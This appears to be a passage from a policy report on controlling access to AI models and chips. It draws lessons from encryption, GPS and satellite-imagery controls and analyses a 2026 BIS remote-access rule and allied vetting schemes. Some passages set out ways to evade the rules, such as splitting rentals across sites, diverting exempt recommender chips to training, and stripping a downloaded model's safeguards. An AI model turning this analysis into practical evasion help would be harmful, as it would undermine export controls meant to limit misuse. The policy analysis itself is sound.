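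| GPS | Error of about 100 metres | 1990–2000, with a break for the Gulf War | Correction services and civilian demand |
| Satellite images in general | Typically 0.5 metres in the 2000s, with a 24-hour delay on some licences | Mostly removed by 2023 | Foreign competitors |
| Satellite images of Israel | 2 metres, then 0.4 metres | Since 1998 | Foreign competitors, though only in part |

Foreign availability was decisive only for satellite images, because the law eventually required officials to act on it. For encryption, the government ignored foreign products for years, and they mattered mainly because they gave American companies a reason to lobby. GPS had no equally good foreign rival in general use in 2000, but anyone who bought the right receiver could already get around the deliberate error, so it mostly burdened people who hadn't.

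All the controls probably worked for a time against users without much skill or money. The 40-bit limit kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products, and a guerrilla group in 1992 might not have had a GPS correction service. The government said its encryption controls worked, but it gave most of them up that same month. Nobody has counted any attacks the controls prevented.

The rules that replaced the original limits were narrower. Encryption rules came to depend more on the customer than on key length. Diffie and Landau point out that encryption good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is indistinguishable from encryption good enough for a top-secret message, so strength was a poor guide to danger. The military switched from degrading GPS everywhere to blocking it in particular places. Image licences now depend on what a restriction could still prevent a buyer from getting.

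### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A company couldn't recall or repair encryption software it had exported, which is partly why export-grade modes were still around in 2015. Developers likewise can't recall or repair model weights that people have downloaded. GPS is a closer precedent for hosted models, which providers can change or withdraw any day, because the government controlled the satellites and could end the deliberate error in civilian signals overnight for every receiver in the world.

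The provider of a hosted model can also see how customers use it, which none of the older suppliers could do. GPS satellites only broadcast, so their operators couldn't tell whether an ambulance or a missile was using the signal. A company that sold encryption didn't see its customers' messages. A single cap on all AI users, like the single error in the GPS signal, would waste that advantage.

Price makes a limit on AI easier to sustain, in one respect, than the limit on encryption was. Everyone wanted 128-bit encryption because it cost about as much to run as 40-bit. The best AI models cost much more to run than ordinary ones, and many customers already choose a cheaper model for routine work. Those customers would lose little if a regulator restricted the most capable model, but the security firms and researchers who need it would lose a great deal, as Brokat's bank customers would have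 without a German supplier.

AI models are harder to measure. Officials could read a key length from a product's specification and a ground sample distance from a satellite's design. Neither measured danger well, but exporters could tell which side of the limit their product fell on. Training compute and public rankings are much rougher guides to what a model can do.

The largest difference between satellite images and AI models is how quickly competitors catch up. A competitor in satellite images has to design, finance and launch a satellite, which takes years, so a rule could lag behind the market and still restrict something. Open models catch up within months, so even a yearly review of foreign availability would often come too late.

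## Can one country's access limits be enforced in another?

A government can order a provider on its own soil to limit a model, and the order affects users everywhere because their requests all go to that provider's computers. A letter from Washington ended access to Fable 5 for users in Canada in this way. The government has no such control over a provider in another country, or over a copy that somebody has already downloaded. The effect of its limits abroad therefore depends largely on what else foreign users can get.

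### The best willing supplier

Suppose each model is scored on how well it does some task, such as breaking into a network. What a user can do depends on the best model that any supplier will provide, including models the user can download. If the restricted model scores *R* and the best remaining one scores *B*, the restriction lowers the best score available to the user by max(0, *R* − *B*). When *R* is 100 and *B* is 90, the user loses 10 points. When another supplier also offers a model that scores 100, the user loses only the time it takes to switch.

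*B* differs between users, sometimes in ways a government wouldn't want. Suppose the United States bars foreigners from two American models that score 100 and 95. A Chinese model available online scores 88, and an open model scores 80. A hospital in Munich that can't send patient records to China has to use the open model, which scores 20 points below the best American one. A criminal in Munich who buys a stolen American account for the model that scores 95 loses only 5 points.

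The formula also shows that keeping users below some level of ability requires every country with a supplier above that level to impose the limit, since a single country that stays out can make the limit ineffective. The best open models are mostly Chinese and trail American closed ones by three to seven months, so the United States can keep its models' newest abilities from most foreigners for about that long by itself, but needs China's help to do so for longer.

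### Ways round a provider's limits

Some foreign users will try to get the restricted model itself. The distillation campaigns described earlier used false identities and resellers, which work as easily across borders as within them. A company can also buy access through a foreign subsidiary, which doesn't have to lie until the provider forbids this.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling access to its models to any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it doesn't offer Claude, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary lost access too.

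A 50% ownership test is easy to state, but a company can pass it even if a Chinese investor holds 49% of the shares and most of the board seats. A test based on headquarters can miss companies that move. Manus, the agent maker that left China for Singapore in 2025, might have counted as Singaporean within months. A provider can check who controls a customer instead of who owns it, but then it has to read shareholder agreements, which takes longer than checking a company register.

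Ownership rules also affect only customers who identify themselves truthfully. The distillation campaigns of 2026 all became known after Anthropic introduced its rule. The rule probably stopped some ordinary business customers but did little to stop copiers who used false names.

Providers can catch more customers who use false names by sharing information, as US security agencies have recommended. Suppose three providers each catch such a customer 70% of the time, independently of one another. If they don't share their findings, a customer who applies to all three has a 66% chance of getting access from at least one. If all three refuse any customer that one of them catches, the chance falls below 3%.

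Mistakes spread in the same way. If each of three providers wrongly flags 2% of honest customers, almost 6% would lose access to all three. Such an error would be especially hard for a foreign customer to correct, since the customer may have no lawyer or regulator in the provider's country.

### A licence for remote computing

The most extensive attempt so far to enforce an access limit abroad applies to chips rather than models. Lennart Heim, a computing policy researcher, explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* why enforcement is difficult. Unlike with a missile, people can use an AI chip without possessing it, because they can "dial in remotely". A Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

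On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule against this, which took effect three days later. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) points out that it is an interim final rule, which lets the Commerce Department skip much of the usual procedure. The rule is already in force, but the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. Following Executive Order 14434, the rule uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI, but this doesn't change what it covers.

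The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the new rule narrows BIS's 2009 position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. The rule requires a licence for the chips rather than the computing. A supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to certain customers.

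Those customers are companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under US arms embargoes, which include China. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered there. A Chinese engineer who rents a few chips for a Canadian employer doesn't count, so the test is much easier to apply than the June order on Fable 5. BIS will consider licence applications case by case.

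"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, the measure of chip computing power explained in the section on export law. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones, which are networked to operate as a whole by sharing resources, balancing work and replicating data. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

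The rule also applies to chips that left the United States years ago. A data centre in Johor, Malaysia, might have bought its chips in 2024 to serve local banks. If in 2027 it starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, although no chip has moved. Whoever owns or runs the centre must get the licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase. The requirement still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server.

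Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. An operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if officials are slow. Data centres that keep serving these customers above the limit without a licence "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable.

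The United States can influence a company outside its territory by threatening to withhold chips. A Malaysian operator may have no American assets for a court to seize, but it will want the next generation of chips. The United States has less leverage over a user who has downloaded a model and needs nothing more from an American supplier.

### What the limit allows

An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them. Converting the limit into training time starts with dividing the 12,000,000 TPP by 16, since developers often train with 16-bit numbers. This gives 750,000 trillion operations a second at full speed. Real training runs are much slower because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40% efficiency, a reasonable assumption for a large run, a site exactly at the limit performs about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

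The table shows how long some jobs would take. The figure for DeepSeek-V3, the model that preceded the company's breakthrough in early 2025, comes from applying the usual rule of thumb to the model size and amount of training data that DeepSeek published.

| Job | Operations | Time at one site | Sites needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the imaginary 200-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 7 minutes | 1 |
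| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months | 2 |
| Reaching the EU's line for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 13 months | 5 |
| Reaching the threshold in the former US code for weights | 10²⁶ | 10½ years | 43 |

Using 8-bit numbers, as some developers do for much of the work, could cut these times by up to half. Even then, a single site at the limit can't produce a new frontier model from scratch, because nobody would spend five years training one model. It can produce a model of the kind that surprised officials in Washington in 2025, and it can remove a downloaded model's safeguards within a few hours.

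The limit leaves even more room for running models. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter. At 20% efficiency, a site at the limit could run the 200-billion-parameter model at around 375,000 tokens a second, or 32 billion a day. That is enough for about 320 of AISI's simulated break-ins a day, at 100 million tokens each. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the rule as preventing the training or running of advanced models that could support military and intelligence work. By these estimates, the rule appears to slow training but still allow models to be run on a large scale.

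The limit applies to the combined speed of the chips a company rents, not to the total computation it runs on them, so a company could rent 750 H100s for three years without exceeding it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have capped each customer's total operations per year instead, but it would then have needed usage records from every operator. With a limit on speed, officials can look up a chip's total processing performance (TPP) and count the chips.

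The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show, because BIS reasons that they don't pose the same threat. But these systems need large numbers of advanced chips, which can also train a language model overnight, when demand for recommendations is low. If a company rented 5,000 H100s for recommendations and diverted them to training for eight hours a night, it could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The exemption spares online shops a pointless burden, but it depends on an operator who can tell recommendation work from model training and is willing to check.

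### Splitting the work

Because the limit applies to each data centre or linked group, a customer could rent just under 760 H100s at each of ten unrelated sites. Much useful work can be split between unconnected sites, such as serving different users, testing different training methods or generating practice problems for a later model. An operator who sees only one site would have no reason to suspect that the customer is using others.

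Training one model at several sites is harder, because the sites must repeatedly combine their results. For the 200-billion-parameter model, each exchange means sending about 400 gigabytes, which takes more than five minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Ordinary training combines results every few seconds, so it would be far too slow over such a connection. If the sites combined their results only once an hour, the exchanges would take up about 9% of their time. Researchers have developed methods that tolerate such long gaps, though they make training somewhat less efficient.

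Methods for training a model across several sites also have legitimate uses. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* lists a RAND study from July 2026 on pooling Europe's computers to train frontier models. A technique that lets European laboratories train a model across several modest sites would also let a Chinese customer train one across rented sites.

BIS could plausibly say that an hourly exchange makes the sites "linked", because they would be sharing a workload over a network. But the customer would have created the link, perhaps without telling the operators, so each operator could honestly report that its own centre was not linked to any other. BIS could deal with this by adding up what each customer rents worldwide, but operators in many countries, including competitors, would have to report their customers to one place.

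### Who would check?

The rule leaves most of the checking to companies. Data centres, chip foundries and exporters must examine their customers, including whether people in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. An exporter that sells to a data centre in good faith can't easily find out who rents the machines two years later.

Officials could inspect a random sample of data centres. If a country has 200 and ten are over the limit, a sample of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of the ten. But inspectors can count the chips in a data centre without learning who is using them. To find out, they need the operator's billing records and the customers' ownership papers, which American officials may see only if the host country's law allows it.

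BIS has tried customer checks on exports to China itself. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) made some chip exports conditional on the buyer screening out unauthorised remote users. It also capped shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity of the same product going to American customers, and required an independent laboratory to check the contents of each shipment before it left. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls verification of intended use inside China "structurally very difficult", because companies can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits. The laboratory check cannot detect what happens to the chips after they leave.

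The best public evidence that chips are diverted to China comes from trade statistics. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) compares Taiwan's reported server exports to China with China's reported server imports from Taiwan, and finds that China's figure is 75 times higher. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a server that travels from Taiwan through Malaysia to China appears only in China's figures. The category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China, but the servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which fits AI servers much better.

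Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have ended up in China. They sell this kind of data, and most of their evidence is private. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them, or 1,400 times the rental limit. If the estimate is even roughly right, smuggling matters far more than a customer who rents 750 chips at each of a few sites.

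BIS responded to diversion with a second control, which requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file reports, which Stan describes as monthly. This makes it easier for an American cloud company to expand in Singapore than for a Singaporean one.

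Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS published no evidence for choosing each of the five countries and no measure of success. The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China, but BIS doesn't mention the company.

BIS also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a worse status under US export rules. It may put foreign companies and people involved in evasion on the Entity List, which restricts what they can receive from American suppliers. A government that loses its chip supply because of one dishonest operator has a strong reason to inspect the others. That reason would be stronger if BIS defined "tolerate", because without a definition, a country that finds ten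 violations may appear worse than one that does not inspect at all.

Suppliers reacted before any of these penalties were imposed. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia had its server manufacturers stop deliveries to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended loans. They estimate that $11 billion or more of business was at stake in 2026. As with Fable 5 in June, companies that couldn't quickly separate lawful customers from forbidden ones stopped serving both.

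The rule largely leaves out data centres in the United States, where Washington has the most power. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres there and use them from abroad, because the chips never leave the country. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS restrict this too, and Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, expected that bill or a similar one to advance. It isn't obvious that closing this route should come first, because an American operator has to answer American subpoenas and can cut off a customer the same day. If a Chinese company is going to rent chips somewhere, the United States would have more control over them in Virginia than in Johor.

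### What allies can refuse and what they can add

Allies have objected to Washington deciding their access. When the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, two senior members of the European Commission publicly objected that it would restrict chip sales to some EU countries and not others. Morrison Foerster notes that the decision not to enforce the rule followed protests from partners, allies and industry. The June 2026 order gave allies a new reason to worry, because it cut off friendly countries overnight and the first exemption covered only US institutions.

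A hospital in Warsaw that might lose its American model on a Friday evening has a reason to install a Chinese open model as a backup, even if it is worse. If enough customers do this, developers outside American control earn more and improve their models faster. In the terms used above, a harsh limit today raises *B*, so later limits remove less.

The EU's power over foreign providers comes from its customers rather than its suppliers. The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. A provider with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion risks a fine of up to €1.2 billion, so it will probably comply as long as its European business is worth more to it than the cost of complying.

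The European Commission can keep a model from Europeans or set conditions on its sale, but it can't stop a provider from responding by leaving the market, or make it bring the model back. The Commission also has little power over a foreign laboratory that posts weights online and has no European staff, sales or assets.

European duties that concern the model itself may also affect people elsewhere. A company that tests a model before selling it in France has tested it for Brazil as well, because the weights are the same. Limits on users have much less effect abroad. A provider can change a setting to give French and Brazilian customers different caps, so a strict European cap would not slow down a criminal in São Paulo.

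If a government wants foreign users to prove who they are, its allies can vet users in their own countries better than Washington or a provider can. Poland, for example, can check a Polish security firm against its company register, tax files and criminal records, and can prosecute the firm's directors if they resell access. American providers could accept that check in place of their own if the two countries agreed to recognise each other's vetted users. The EU and the United States have recognised each other's trusted traders in customs since 2012, so the legal form is familiar. Under a related approach in the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have approved data centre operators in advance instead of licensing each shipment.

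One careless member country could let unsuitable users into the whole scheme. If 15 countries each had a 2% chance a year of certifying a front company, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be 26%. Providers should therefore keep the right to monitor and suspend certified users, and the certifying country should have to investigate within days. The scheme would also need a way to give access to honest firms in countries outside it. Otherwise it would be only a slightly longer version of the Diffusion Rule's list of 18 partners.

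### What only rivals can add

No alliance of this kind can stop Chinese developers from publishing a model, though the United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither announcement mentioned limits on access to models.

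A limited agreement might still suit both sides. Each government says it fears that criminals will use AI to attack infrastructure, and each could agree to delay the publication of weights for models above some level of cyber ability. If Chinese open models would otherwise match an American one after four months, and Beijing held them back for another three, defenders everywhere would have seven months instead of four to fix their software. China's draft catalogue would give Beijing a way to impose the delay, because makers of the largest models would need a licence to publish them, even if that licence were automatic.

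Such a promise would also be unusually easy to verify, because anyone can download a published model and test it. A breach would be obvious within days. A promise to cap foreigners' use of an online model would be harder to check, though test accounts could reveal some breaches. A promise not to pass weights privately to a friendly army would be the hardest to check, because a breach might leave no public trace. The politics are less favourable, since Chinese companies win foreign customers by publishing their models, and Beijing would want something in return, most likely chips.

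| Limit | Who has to take part |
|---|---|
| Caps, tiers and shutdowns for a hosted model with no equal elsewhere | The provider's own country |
| Safety conditions on models sold in a large market | The country or bloc with the customers |
| Limits on renting chips abroad | The countries that control the chips, and the host countries for any serious inspection |
| Reliable vetting of foreign users | The users' home countries |
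| Keeping an ability from the public after foreign developers can match it | Every country with such a developer, including rivals |
| Withdrawing weights that people have already downloaded | No group of countries could do this reliably |
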